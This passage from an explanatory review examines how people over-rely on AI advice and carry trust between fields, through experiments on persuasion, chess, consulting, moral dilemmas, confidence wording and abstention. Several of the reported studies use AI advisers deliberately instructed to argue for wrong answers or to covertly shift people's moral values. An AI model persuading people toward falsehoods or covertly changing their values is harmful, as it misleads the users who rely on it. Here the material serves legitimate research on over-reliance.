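| Sure of their answer, had seen correct answers | 67% | not tested | 21% |
| Sure of their answer, had not seen them | 38% | not tested | 48% |

The first two rows come from separate experiments with 123 and 128 students. The last two come from the third experiment, in which researchers randomly chose which students would see the correct answers. In that experiment, 203 students talked to the AI, and the fifth question was the one they had answered most confidently and correctly. The adviser always argued for the wrong option.

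When participants saw the correct answers, they followed advisers with good records much more often than those with poor records. An adviser's past accuracy made no detectable difference when participants didn't see the answers. The gap between follow rates of 38% and 48% could easily be due to chance (p = 0.35), so it isn't evidence that people prefer an adviser who is always wrong.

Switching was a reasonable gamble for the 67% who gave up a right answer, even though that figure looks like the worst failure in the table. They had felt sure about all four earlier questions but got two wrong, while the adviser got all four right. After that, they should have expected the adviser to be right when they disagreed, but the researchers had arranged a case in which it was wrong.

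The 61% switching rate is harder to defend. These participants had watched the adviser argue for four wrong answers in a row, so its disagreement was a reason to keep their own answer. They were unsure about the fifth question, but 61% is clearly higher than the share the researchers estimated would have switched by chance, which was about 40%.

Participants who never saw the correct answers still resisted some of the adviser's false arguments. In the first four conversations of the third experiment, the adviser persuaded 81% of those who disagreed with it when it argued for the correct answer and 48% when it argued for a wrong one. Yet they trusted it no less in the fifth conversation. Jones and colleagues suggest that people may feel sure enough to keep their own answer but not sure enough to conclude that the adviser is unreliable.

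This resistance also depended on how confident participants were. Across all four experiments, if participants had been 90% sure of the answer the AI argued against, it was about 17 percentage points more persuasive when arguing for the truth than for a falsehood. If they had been only 50% sure, the difference was about 1 point. Participants who rated themselves as more expert in physics, logic or probability got more answers right, but they were no harder to persuade.

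Part of the adviser's influence came from the conversation itself. In the third experiment, 42% of participants who talked to the AI switched, compared with 17% of those who saw only a one-line message stating its answer. After four wrong answers and feedback on each, only 6% followed the one-line message.

### Trust that starts high

The fourth experiment compared AI advisers with human ones. Of 263 American adults, some chatted with GPT-5 and the rest with another participant who had the same instructions to persuade. Everyone saw the correct answers. In the first conversation, before the adviser had a track record, people who disagreed with their adviser switched to its answer 83% of the time if it was the AI and 50% of the time if it was a human. The rates in the fifth conversation were as follows.

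| Adviser | Always right before | Right half the time before |
|---|---|---|
| AI | 90% | 55% |
| Human | 51% | 45% |

A poor record greatly reduced the AI's success, while a perfect one seemed to increase it little. Jones and colleagues conclude that trust in AI advisers starts high and is lost rather than gained. The claim that trust is not gained is less certain, because the advisers in the first conversation were mostly arguing for right answers, which are easier to defend, whereas only half of the answers in the fifth were right. When the researchers used a baseline with the same mix of right and wrong answers, a perfect record raised the AI's success from 74% to 90% (p = 0.041). Another way of adjusting for the mix left the rise uncertain.

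The AI gained significantly more from a good record than human advisers did. Human advisers may have gained less because they explained their correct answers badly. When arguing for a right answer, they made false statements in 35% of conversations, compared with 5% for the AI. Another possible reason is that people expect machines to behave consistently and so treat their past accuracy as a better guide. There is some evidence against this. The researchers didn't tell participants which kind of adviser they had, and although nearly everyone who talked to the AI recognised it, those who talked to a human were split about evenly on whether it was a human or an AI. This second group was about as easy to persuade whichever they believed.

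All four experiments used the same kinds of question throughout, so they show how people fail to learn that an adviser is poor, but not that trust moves from one field to another. They do suggest how the two problems could combine. If people already follow an unfamiliar AI most of the time, its success elsewhere can't make them follow it much more, but whatever trust they bring to a new field will probably last if nobody tells them the answers. The programmer's confidence in her assistant's carbohydrate figures can be harmful even if it never rises above its level on the first evening.

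Real use differs from these experiments in ways that could make people more or less careful. Participants earned nothing for being right, and conversations in the first experiment averaged little more than a minute. The adviser also misled them deliberately, whereas an ordinary assistant with poor knowledge of nutrition would do so by mistake.

### A sudden drop in quality

In a chess experiment, 100 participants chose a move in each of 30 rounds, first on their own and then with an AI's suggestion. For one group, the suggestions were good 80% of the time in the first 20 rounds and 20% of the time after that. *Measuring Human Resilience to Unreliable AI Assistance* (Liu, 2026) reanalyses data from this experiment and four others.

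In rounds 11 to 20, 70% of this group's final moves were good. The figure fell to 21% in rounds 21 to 25 and rose to 33% in the last five rounds. The moves people chose before seeing the AI's suggestion did not get worse by as much, so the bad advice caused the drop.

A person who always followed the AI would have scored 20% after the change, and participants did about that badly for the first five rounds. By the end they had regained a quarter of what they had lost. Liu also reports that only 8% of the people whose earlier scores were high enough to analyse got back to at least 90% of their earlier level. That comparison is too demanding, because they had reached the earlier level with a good AI's help and might not have returned to it even if they had ignored the bad advice completely.

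The experiment doesn't show that the good record made people slow to reject the bad advice, because they might have followed a bad AI just as readily in the first round. A second group had the opposite sequence, with suggestions that were good 20% of the time at first and 80% later. Researchers could compare how often each group followed bad suggestions when it first encountered the weak AI. Liu does not report this comparison, and it would be imperfect because the first group would already have had 20 rounds of practice. The experiment also stayed within one field, since every round was chess.

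Two of the other datasets show the effect of occasional bad advice from a mostly good AI. In each, people made 24 judgments before and after seeing the AI's recommendation, which was wrong in five cases. One group were non-experts judging art, and the other had an average of 15.5 years' experience in dermatology.

| | Art (244 people) | Dermatology (223 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Right before seeing wrong advice | 51% | 51% |
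| Right after seeing wrong advice | 34% | 44% |
| Kept a right answer when the AI was wrong | 67% | 85% |
| Changed a wrong answer when the AI was right | 31% | 10% |

The dermatology group lost less from wrong advice than the art group, but it also gained less from right advice. If both groups would have scored 51% without the AI on the 19 cases where it was right, the art group would have gained nearly three right answers per person from the AI and lost about one. The dermatology group would have gained about one and lost less than half of one. The less cautious art group would therefore have benefited more overall, even though it followed more wrong advice. Within the art study, people who did better when the AI was wrong tended to do worse when it was right.

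If someone moving from an AI's strong field to its weak one became more resistant to its advice in both, the good advice she rejected in the strong field would offset the benefit of avoiding bad advice in the weak one. She needs to become more resistant only in the weak field, which requires knowing which field is weak.

People may also score poorly after bad AI advice for reasons unrelated to the advice. In a third dataset, 258 people planned trips, and their accuracy after wrong advice ranged from 21% to 72% depending on the task. But they had been about as inaccurate before they saw the advice, which lowered their accuracy by less than 2 points on average.

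### Consultants with a confident assistant

The best-known evidence from professional work is a 2023 field experiment that Dell'Acqua and colleagues ran with Boston Consulting Group. It involved 758 of the firm's consultants and used GPT-4, then the most capable model available. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026) includes the experiment in a review of how people handle wrong answers from AI.

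About half of the consultants developed and marketed an idea for a new shoe, a task that suited GPT-4. Graders scored their work on a 10-point scale. The average was 4.4 for consultants without AI and 5.7 to 5.9 for those with it. AI users also finished more of the tasks and worked faster.

The other half advised a fictional company on which of its brands had the most growth potential. The researchers and the firm had designed this case so that GPT-4 would get it wrong without a lot of guidance. The spreadsheet seemed to contain everything needed to answer the question, but interviews with company insiders included details that changed the answer.

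| | No AI | GPT-4 | GPT-4 and a guide to prompting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chose the right brand | 84% | 71% | 60% |
| Average time | 38 minutes | 31 minutes | 26 minutes |
| Coherence of the recommendation, out of 10 | 5.9 | 6.9 | 7.3 |

Access to GPT-4 lowered the share of correct recommendations by an average of 19 percentage points among professionals working on the kind of problem their firm uses in job interviews. A guide to prompting may have lowered it further, although the difference between GPT-4 users with and without the guide could be due to chance (p = 0.08). Newer models might well solve this case.

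As the last row shows, graders who did not know the right answer found the AI users' recommendations more coherent, including the wrong ones. A client who judged recommendations by their coherence would therefore have been more impressed by the AI users, even though they were wrong more often.

This experiment can't show whether consultants trusted GPT-4 on the brand problem because they carried over trust from other work it did well. Each consultant worked on either the shoe or the brands, so nobody moved from one kind of task to the other. The consultants who advised on brands began with a practice case that they solved without AI, so the experiment gave them no earlier experience of good AI advice. They may have had such experience from their own use of ChatGPT, but they may equally have followed the advice to save time, or because they found a fluent wrong answer convincing in itself.

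The researchers asked how often the consultants had used ChatGPT and how familiar they were with such tools. Adjusting for the answers hardly changed the estimated harm. This shows that the groups were comparable, as random assignment had already made likely, but not whether frequent users were harmed more than occasional ones. A direct test would have had some consultants do the shoe task with GPT-4 first, then compared them on the brand problem with colleagues who had not.

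None of the studies that Blanchard and colleagues reviewed varied the subject of the AI's answers to test whether people become more sceptical when they reach a subject where errors are common. Most measured whether people relied on a wrong answer, and few measured whether they had doubted it or tried to check it. Measuring reliance alone doesn't separate people who never suspected a problem from those who checked in the wrong place, and only the first group failed to notice that the advice had become worse.

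### What users do in ordinary conversations

Real conversations give some idea of how often people question an AI outside experiments. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (Biswas and Lin, 2026) analysed 98,007 conversations that users had shared publicly or agreed to release, nearly all from between 2023 and 2025. In 28.7% of the 368,644 replies to an answer that contained something checkable, the user asked for support or confirmation, or disputed the answer, and in the rest the user went on without doing so.

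Nobody assessed whether the AI's answers were right, so a questioning rate of 28.7% may be too low or more than enough. Some users who continued may also have checked the answers elsewhere. A language model classified the replies, and a human reviewer agreed with about nine in ten of those labelled as questioning the AI, but the researchers don't know how many the model missed.

Users questioned the AI more often in areas where errors tend to be visible. Biswas and Lin identified the tenth of longer conversations in which users questioned the AI most often. This group included 14% of the longer conversations that began with a request for technical help, but only 5% of those that began with writing. The difference is consistent with people questioning an AI mainly after something has visibly gone wrong, as when code fails to run, but the AI may also have made more mistakes in technical conversations.

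Doubting one answer seemed to make users only slightly more watchful afterwards, if at all. A user who had just questioned an answer was 25.5 percentage points more likely to question the next, but most of that difference arose because some conversations had many disputes and others had none. When the researchers compared exchanges within the same conversation, their estimates ranged from 3 points less likely to 8 points more likely, depending on the method and conversation length. Participants in the experiments by Jones and colleagues similarly resisted some false arguments without becoming warier of the adviser.

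Some people hesitate and then accept the answer anyway. Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models*, asked 77 people to answer a quiz, summarise an article and plan a trip with an assistant whose answers contained planted errors. The researchers logged every click and keystroke. The participants who let the most errors through tended to skip the instructions and paste in whole passages. When they had doubts, they often asked the assistant another question and then adopted what it had said. Those who let few errors through read the task carefully first and edited what they pasted.

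Asking an assistant whether it is sure is a weak check, because the second answer comes from the same source as the first. The experiment may exaggerate how much people depend on AI, since the instructions required participants to use AI and warned that they might be paid less if they didn't take part seriously. Like the conversation records, the experiment did not vary the AI's past performance, so neither can show that past success made people careless.

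### Moral advice

The programmer could eventually find out that a carbohydrate figure was wrong by weighing her food or measuring her blood sugar. People who take advice on a moral question may have no similar way to check it. Without an agreed right answer, researchers also can't calculate how much weight the advice should get, so they can measure how much it changes people's judgments but not directly whether it changes them too much.

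Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl (2025), in *ChatGPT's advice drives moral judgments with or without justification*, partly avoided this problem. They used a standard dilemma in which a runaway trolley will kill five people unless someone pushes a stranger off a bridge into its path. Soon after its release in late 2022, ChatGPT had sometimes recommended sacrificing one person to save five and sometimes recommended against it when the researchers changed only the wording of the question. Whatever the right answer is, a person whose verdict depends on which reply she got is relying on advice that is close to random.

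In May 2023, participants read one of the two replies, either with ChatGPT's argument or as a bare recommendation. Some were told that it came from ChatGPT, and others that it came from a moral adviser. The analysis covers the 1,269 participants who correctly recalled the source and the advice.

| Source of the advice | Thought pushing was right, after advice to push | Thought pushing was right, after advice not to |
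|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, with an argument | 70% | 27% |
| ChatGPT, without an argument | 77% | 23% |
| Moral adviser, with an argument | 75% | 18% |
| Moral adviser, without an argument | 78% | 19% |

The 43-point difference in the first row implies that at least 43% of those people would have reached the opposite verdict if ChatGPT had given the opposite advice. Neither the argument nor the source made a reliable difference. Krügel and colleagues suggest that people welcome any advice that lets them escape a painful choice, and justify it to themselves afterwards. Newer versions of ChatGPT recognise this dilemma and decline to take a side, but people can still ask about less familiar ones.

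ChatGPT's reputation in other areas doesn't seem necessary to explain these results. People who followed its advice rated its moral authority at only 2.3 to 2.8 out of 6, lower than others rated the moral adviser's. But they found the advice more plausible than others did when the same words came from the moral adviser. Perhaps they had heard that ChatGPT was clever, and this general impression made its advice sound better. The experiment didn't test this, because it did not vary what participants knew about ChatGPT's performance at other tasks.

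The influence of such advice can also outlast the conversation. In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026), 53 people rated moral scenarios and then discussed eight of them, four with a chatbot instructed to shift their judgments and four with a chatbot that had no such instructions. The persuasive chatbot made people stricter or more lenient, as intended, and the effect was larger two weeks later than immediately afterwards. The other chatbot had no effect. Participants found the two equally likeable and convincing, and did not realise that one had been instructed to persuade them. With so few participants, the size of the effects is uncertain, but there was no sign that they were fading.

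This study did not test whether success in other domains affects how much people follow advice either. A simple test would be to show some participants a model's record in mathematics before it gives moral advice, and show others no record.

### Strategic and political advice

People can observe the consequences of strategic advice, but these come late and depend on much besides the advice. The consultants' brand problem had a right answer only because the researchers designed it to have one. A real company would choose a brand, wait several years, and see sales rise or fall for many reasons besides that choice.

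Suppose good strategic advice leads to success 60% of the time and poor advice 50% of the time. A company would need the results of about 150 decisions to have a good chance of telling them apart. At two major decisions a year, that would take 75 years, and the company would have replaced the AI many times by then. Its managers will have to judge the advice by something else, such as how coherent it sounds or how well the same AI performs at tasks they can check.

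Political advice has the same difficulty, and people also disagree about which outcomes count as success. An adviser who shares a person's politics may seem competent for that reason alone, as the sources in the shape-sorting experiments did. And if people judge unclear advice to be good because they already trust the adviser, as many did with the financial advisers, an AI with a strong reputation could keep gaining trust on questions where its advice has never been tested.

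## Does telling people where an AI is weak, or how sure it is, reduce over-reliance?

People who can't see whether an AI's advice was right could still be told how far to trust it. A developer can publish the AI's accuracy in each field, have it state how sure it is of each answer, or have it decline questions it would probably get wrong. In one experiment, a plain statement of doubt led people to accept fewer wrong answers to medical questions. Nobody knows yet whether such measures stop people from extending their trust in an AI from one field to another, because the experiments did not show people a strong record in one field before testing their reliance on the AI in another.

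### An accuracy figure for each field

Users can judge an AI's nutrition advice better from its measured accuracy in nutrition than from its record in code. A general warning that AI can make mistakes does not help in the same way, because it applies equally to both fields.

Suppose the programmer asks her assistant yes-or-no questions, half about code and half about nutrition. She is right 70% of the time in both fields without help. The assistant is right 95% of the time about code and 60% about nutrition.

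| What she does | Right about code | Right about nutrition | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follows the assistant in both fields | 95% | 60% | 77.5% |
| Heeds a general warning and keeps her own answers | 70% | 70% | 70% |
| Knows the figure for each field and follows whoever is better | 95% | 70% | 82.5% |

If she fully heeded a general warning, she would do worse than if she trusted the assistant everywhere. She does best with the separate figures, though they also lead her to ignore some good advice. If her errors and the assistant's are independent, ignoring the assistant on nutrition avoids 28 mistakes in every 100 questions but misses 18 corrections.

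Most people ignore general warnings at least some of the time. Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026), in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, point out that all the major chatbots carry such warnings, yet users often accept wrong answers without question. Users might accept even more wrong answers without the warnings, and the paper cites a finding by Metzger and colleagues that disclaimers about a model's limitations can reduce over-trust. But a general drop in trust doesn't show that disclaimers reduce carryover, because for that trust would have to fall more in the weak field than in the strong one.

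General warnings may do little, partly because most users already know that chatbots make mistakes. In *When Should I Trust This?*, Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,000 American chatbot users in May 2025, and 81% said they had received false or inaccurate answers in the past 30 days. These users lack information about where the mistakes are. Of those surveyed, 79% thought it important to know when a chatbot is unsure about health, compared with 59% for everyday matters such as recipes and 42% for games and entertainment.

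A warning that appears on every answer can't help people tell good answers from bad ones. In a later experiment, Warren and colleagues showed some participants a correct starting dose for labetalol, a blood pressure drug, and others a dose five times as high. Both answers ended with the same advice to see a healthcare professional. *A Proposed Rubric for Evaluating Expressed Clinical Reasoning* (2026) would give such a generic hedge 2 points out of 5. An answer that names the source of the doubt, such as a missing chest X-ray, would get 3. These scores reflect the designers' judgment of good medical communication and aren't based on tests of how patients respond.

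Developers can also describe the cases in which a model fails. *Improving Human-AI Collaboration With Descriptions of AI Behavior* (Cabrera, Perer and Hong, 2023) proposes that these descriptions be actionable, simple and significant. An actionable description helps the user decide whether to rely on the AI and, if it is wrong, what to do instead. A simple one is short and easy to remember. A significant one covers common behaviour or the failures with the worst consequences, because users are unlikely to read a complete list.

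A useful note might tell the programmer that the assistant often misjudges carbohydrates in photos of mixed dishes, and that she should weigh the rice. If the note appeared when she uploaded the photo, she would see it just as she moved from coding, where she had good evidence of the assistant's reliability, to nutrition, where she didn't. Such notes are therefore a promising remedy for carryover, but the three principles don't show that they work. To test them, researchers would have to give people the same good experience with code, show the note to only some of them, and compare how closely the two groups then followed the nutrition advice.

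Developers would also have to decide how narrow each field should be. Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests AI models, advises people who need factual knowledge to choose a model based on their use case instead of its general performance. But a model could score well on health questions and still estimate carbohydrates poorly, and no developer can test every task its users might think of.

### Confidence in each answer

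A user can't tell from a score for a whole field which answers in it are good. Suppose the assistant is right about nutrition 60% of the time overall, but 90% of the time on a quarter of the questions and 50% on the rest. If it told the programmer which questions were in each group, she could follow it on the first group and trust herself on the others. She would then be right 75% of the time, compared with 70% on her own.

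Stating confidence helps only if the assistant's confidence is accurate in nutrition as well as in code. Suppose a user has learned from code that "90% sure" means right nine times out of ten. If the assistant also claims to be 90% sure of every nutrition answer but is right only 60% of the time, she would follow every answer. The confidence figures would make her carry over more trust from code to nutrition, because she would have good reason to believe them. Stated confidence can replace an AI's general reputation as a guide only in fields where someone has checked its calibration.

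Besides being calibrated, the assistant has to express more confidence in its right answers than in its wrong ones, which researchers call discrimination. An assistant that gave 60% confidence for every nutrition answer, and got 60% of them right, would be perfectly calibrated, but she would learn no more from its confidence than from its score for the field.

A model's internal confidence can often distinguish right answers from wrong ones better than its users can. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) compared three models' confidence with people's estimates. The models' confidence was calculated from the probabilities they gave to possible answers. Participants read a model's explanation of its answer and estimated how likely the answer was to be right. When a right answer was compared with a wrong one, the models' confidence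 was higher for the right one 75% to 78% of the time, while participants' estimates were higher for it only 59% to 60% of the time. Guessing would have given 50%.

On multiple-choice questions, participants also overestimated how often the models were right. The researchers had chosen questions that covered a wide range of model confidence, so the models got only 50% to 55% right. Some participants may have reasonably expected an AI to do better. Longer explanations made people more confident without helping them tell right answers from wrong ones, which is a clearer sign of poor judgment.

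In a second experiment, the models' answers included phrases such as "I am not sure" or "I am sure", regardless of the models' internal confidence. To simulate an AI that reports its confidence accurately, the researchers analysed only the cases in which the phrase matched the model's confidence. In these cases, participants' estimates were better calibrated and better distinguished right answers from wrong ones.

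But participants' own answers to the multiple-choice questions did not improve. They chose the model's answer 82% of the time. When they chose a different one, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of the same questions. Knowing that an answer is doubtful doesn't help much if a person has no better answer. The experiments covered many subjects but tested judgments of individual answers, so they don't show a reduction in over-reliance or in the carryover of trust from strong subjects to weaker ones.

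### Saying "I'm not sure"

Expressions of doubt from the AI helped more when people could look for the answer elsewhere. In *I'm Not Sure, But*, Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024) asked 404 people eight difficult yes-or-no medical questions and let them use the internet. Most participants also saw answers from an AI search engine, which was wrong on four of the eight questions. For one group, half of the AI's answers began with a phrase such as "I'm not sure, but it seems". Another group saw impersonal versions, such as "It's not clear, but it seems".

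People who saw no expressions of doubt agreed with the AI 81% of the time and got 64% of the questions right. When the AI expressed doubt in the first person on half of its answers, agreement fell to 75% and accuracy rose to 73%. Impersonal expressions of doubt had smaller effects, which could be due to chance. People without the AI got 74% right, so the first-person doubt mostly undid the harm from an unusually inaccurate AI.

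Part of the benefit probably came from extra checking. In the group whose AI sometimes expressed doubt in the first person, people reported doing their own internet search for 34% of the questions where it expressed doubt and 23% of the others. The figure was 19% for people who saw only answers that expressed no doubt, and 93% for people without the AI.

Expressions of doubt also made people reject some correct advice. The next table shows how often participants were right, depending on whether the AI was right and whether it expressed doubt.

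| | AI was right | AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| First-person group, no doubt on this answer | 92% | 44% |
| First-person group, doubt on this answer | 89% | 52% |
| Impersonal group, no doubt on this answer | 95% | 33% |
| Impersonal group, doubt on this answer | 83% | 48% |

First-person doubt lowered people's accuracy by 3 points when the AI was right and raised it by 8 when the AI was wrong. Impersonal doubt lowered it by 12 and raised it by 15. The researchers had added the doubt at random, so participants couldn't use it to tell which answers were wrong. On these figures, random first-person doubt would help only if the AI were right less than about 74% of the time, and random impersonal doubt only if it were right less than about 57% of the time. If the AI were right 90% of the time, impersonal doubt would reduce the number of right answers by about 9 in every 100. These estimates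 are rough because they come from an exploratory analysis, but they suggest that an AI that hedges equally in all fields could do more harm than good where it is strong.

When the AI gave a wrong answer without expressing doubt, people in the first-person group also got 44% of the questions right, compared with 33% for people who never saw any doubt. Perhaps seeing doubt on some answers made them more careful with others, but the impersonal group showed no such effect. All the questions were medical, so the experiment shows less over-reliance within one field but doesn't test whether that caution carries over to other fields.

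First-person doubt also made people less keen to use the system, lowering their average rating from 3.25 to 2.91 out of 5. Most participants thought the AI expressed doubt because it couldn't answer the question properly, which is a good reason to check the answer. A few thought it was avoiding liability or following a rule about medical advice, which gave them less reason to check.

### Why people misread confidence

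People respond strongly to the exact words an AI uses. *Relying on the Unreliable* (Zhou, Hwang and colleagues, 2024) used a simulated trivia task to measure how often people relied on answers with different openings.

| Opening | How often people relied on the answer |
|---|---|
| "I'm not sure, maybe it's" | 4% |
| "I'm pretty sure it's" | 52% |
| "I'm pretty confident it's" | 84% |
| "I'm completely sure it's" | 92% |

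Reliance differed by 32 points between "pretty sure" and "pretty confident", though most people would probably say the two phrases mean nearly the same thing. A model that tended to use one phrase for code and the other for nutrition could therefore gain or lose trust without any change in its certainty. The opening words mattered much more here than in the experiment by Kim and colleagues, possibly because Kim's participants also saw full answers with links, which gave them other things to judge by. The trivia results show the effect of wording, but not whether people relied too much or carried trust from one field to another.

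Percentages are more precise, but people interpret them differently too. Warren and colleagues interviewed eight people about how they understood an AI's stated confidence. Some took a percentage as the chance that the answer was right, and others as the share of the answer that was right. One thought high confidence meant the AI had already checked the answer, so she didn't need to. Several changed their interpretation during the interview.

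The researchers then ran an experiment with 5,151 American AI users in June 2025. Each saw one chatbot answer about house plant care, a physics calculation or the dose of the drug labetalol. Some answers came with a confidence label or percentage, some with sources, and some with neither. People rated high-confidence answers as only slightly more accurate than low-confidence ones (3.77 versus 3.62 out of 5). The type of indicator also had little effect on trust, and that effect disappeared once participants learned whether the answer was right.

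The indicators understandably matter less at that point, because someone who knows the correct answer doesn't need the AI's confidence to judge it. But that confidence is still evidence of how well calibrated the AI is. After learning the truth, people who had seen high confidence lost more trust on average than those who had seen low confidence, and Warren and colleagues suggest that people judge confident mistakes especially harshly. In the betting experiment by Dhuliawala and colleagues, such mistakes also affected how people used a system's confidence on another type of question.

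Participants rated the medical answers as less accurate than the others, whichever indicator they saw, so people may already be more careful in some fields. But the experiment couldn't show whether accurate confidence labels reduce over-reliance, because high and low confidence labels appeared equally often on right and wrong answers, and participants gave opinions instead of making decisions. Each person also saw only one answer, so the experiment couldn't test whether trust in an AI carries over from one field to another.

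More detailed uncertainty information can make matters worse. Villavicencio and colleagues gave 192 people eight hard medical questions and an AI that was wrong on half of them. Some participants saw one uncertainty score for the whole answer. Others saw a score for each reasoning step, or red highlighting on individual words, darker for more uncertainty. A comparison group saw no uncertainty information.

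The highlighting made people agree with the AI more often. The step-by-step scores did not, but they made people less likely to search the internet or follow links. No version reliably improved accuracy. The plain phrases that Kim and colleagues tested led people to check other sources, while the step-by-step scores seemed to make them rely on the AI's own account of its reasoning.

One problem may be that the highlighting showed how likely the model was to choose each word, not how likely a statement was to be true. A model can choose every word of a false sentence with high probability. Users may also have assumed that unhighlighted words were safe. The experiment found no reduction in over-reliance within medicine, and it did not test carryover from another field.

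### Declining to answer

If an AI declines to answer when it is likely to be wrong, users don't have to interpret its stated confidence. Suppose the programmer's assistant answered only the quarter of nutrition questions on which it is right 90% of the time. She would be right 75% of the time overall, the same as if she had used accurate confidence figures perfectly. For every 100 questions, she would miss about 11 useful corrections and avoid about 26 misleading answers.

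With numerical estimates, an assistant that declines to answer helps people who overweight its advice but harms those who already use it well. In the earlier example of a weak field, the best weight for the advice was 0.2, which reduced the mean squared error from 100 to 80. If the assistant declined to answer, the error of a user who gave the advice that weight would return to 100, while the error of a user who gave it a weight of 0.8 would fall from 260 to 100.

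Artificial Analysis's AA-Omniscience tests factual knowledge in six fields and measures how often a model guesses instead of declining to answer. Of the questions a model fails to answer correctly, the "hallucination rate" is the share it answers wrongly rather than declines. The overall score penalises wrong answers, so a model can come first without answering the most questions correctly. In one set of results, Claude Fable 5.1 answered the most questions correctly, at 67%, but GPT-6 Astra scored slightly higher overall, by 44 to 43, presumably because it gave fewer wrong answers.

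A model can have a high hallucination rate and still get most questions right. Suppose two models each answer 60 out of 100 questions correctly. On the remaining 40, one model guesses 60% of the time and the other guesses 5% of the time.

| Guessing rate | Right | Wrong | Declined | Share of its answers that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 60 | 24 | 16 | 71% |
| 5% | 60 | 2 | 38 | 97% |

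Users should trust an answer from the second model much more, although both models know the same amount. But a low rate doesn't show that a model knows a lot, since a model that declined every question would have a rate of zero. In the same set of results, Artificial Analysis found the lowest rate, 1%, in MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model.

A single rate for six fields also doesn't show whether a model declines to answer in the fields where it should. Suppose the programmer's assistant declines coding questions it can't answer correctly but guesses at nutrition questions. She may conclude that it answers only when it is likely to be right, and so trust its carbohydrate estimate more than one from an assistant that always answers. Good abstention in one field could therefore increase overweighting in another. The test scores can't show whether this happens, because they measure models without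 users.

*The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment on whether people are more willing to accept an AI's financial advice when it declines to answer some questions. In the experiment, 455 people made eight decisions, such as which credit card to choose. For each decision, they chose an option, saw the AI's advice if it gave any, and could then change their choice. The AI advised one group on all eight decisions but gave the other group no advice on two of the middle four. The researchers then measured how often people in each group switched to the AI's recommendation on the last two decisions.

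| | AI always advised | AI sometimes declined |
|---|---|---|
| People who rated their financial skills highly | 38% | 53% |
| Everyone else | 73% | 68% |

The first row covers the quarter of participants with the highest opinion of their own skills. Abstention affected them differently from the rest, and the difference is statistically significant. The fall among everyone else could easily be due to chance.

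Abstention seems to have kept the confident group from becoming less receptive to the AI's advice, rather than making them more receptive. When their first choice was poor, they took the advice 61% of the time before the AI first declined to advise and 67% afterwards. Among similar people whose AI always advised, the figure fell from 57% to 41%.

Wolczynski and colleagues think that people who trust their own judgment get tired of comparing it with the AI's. Those whose AI sometimes declined to give advice did report less mental effort. But lower effort accounted for an estimated increase in acceptance of only 2.3 percentage points, so it may be a small part of the explanation.

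Unnecessary corrections may also have played a part. Each decision had two good options. Where the AI declined to advise one group, some people in the other group had already chosen one good option when the AI recommended the other. Confident people may have found this annoying. The researchers found no sign that those who met more disagreement became less receptive, but the two groups had only 115 confident participants in total, so they could have missed a moderate effect.

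The experiment found no evidence that people trusted the AI's remaining answers more when it declined some questions. Participants rated their confidence in each piece of advice from 0 to 100. Abstention changed the ratings of confident participants by about 3 points more than those of the others. This difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.49), though a rise of as much as 10 points remains possible. The researchers had told participants that the AI would advise when its input was likely to help, but it declined at random. An AI that declined for good reasons might justifiably gain more trust.

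All the advice in this experiment was good, so following it was never over-reliance. The results show that abstention can make some people more willing to take good advice within one field. They don't show whether it protects people from bad advice, or whether trust in an AI that declines to answer carries over to a field where it guesses.

The difference between confident and less confident people could matter for carryover, though the experiment compared different people on a single subject, not the same person in two fields. The programmer rates herself highly on code and poorly on nutrition. If the same pattern held for her, an assistant that sometimes declined would keep her listening to its advice on code and might make her slightly less ready to accept its carbohydrate estimates, which would help her in both fields. In the experiment, the people who rated their own skills lowest accepted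 about 70% of the advice whether or not the AI ever declined, and they would have been the most exposed if the advice had been bad.

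## Do feedback, training or separate assistants help?

Some remedies change how people use the AI's answers, not the answers themselves. A developer can give each field its own assistant, let users practise with the correct answers shown, teach them where the AI fails, or make them think before they see its advice. Separate assistants target carryover most directly, because the assistant advising in a weak field no longer looks like the one users learned to trust in a strong field.

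### One voice or four

In the smart-home experiment by Lopez and colleagues, 82 students set the lights in four rooms of a simulated house. For each room, they could move a slider themselves or leave the job to an automated assistant. Half of the students had one voice assistant for the whole house, and the others had a separate assistant for each room, each with its own name and voice. The automation worked perfectly in every room for 12 rounds. Then the living room's automation fell to 60% reliability for 48 rounds, and its assistant announced each failure. Students rated their trust in each room's automation from 0 to 100 before and after this change.

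| | One voice, before | One voice, after | Four voices, before | Four voices, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trust in the living room | 47 | 21 | 45 | 24 |
| Trust in the other rooms (average) | 46 | 65 | 45 | 42 |
| Jobs left to the living room's automation | 35% | 28% | 35% | 22% |
| Jobs left to the other rooms' automation (average) | 34% | 51% | 36% | 35% |

With four assistants, trust fell significantly only in the living room. With one assistant, trust fell in the living room but rose in the three good rooms. Distrust therefore did not spread, and the two explanations suggested by the gauge experiments, averaging and general wariness, cannot account for the rise.

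Students may have judged the good rooms by contrast with the bad one. Lopez and colleagues mention an earlier experiment by Ross in which people also trusted a reliable subsystem more when it was beside an unreliable one. The students may instead have been learning how reliable the system was, since at first they rated a perfect system below 50 out of 100. No group had a living room that kept working, so the experiment can't separate these explanations.

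Behaviour changed less clearly than trust. Across both groups, students used the living room's automation less after it became unreliable and used the other rooms' automation more. Whether they had one assistant or separate ones made no statistically reliable difference to this (p = 0.295). On average, only students with one assistant increased their use of the other rooms' automation. If that difference is real, separate assistants kept people from making more use of automation that always worked. Separate assistants also gave little extra protection against the unreliable automation, because trust in the living room fell to about the same level in both groups.

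Making the parts look different may not be enough to make people judge them separately. Lopez and colleagues describe an experiment by Kluck and colleagues with four drones that differed in colour, size and wing shape. One unreliable drone still affected trust in the others.

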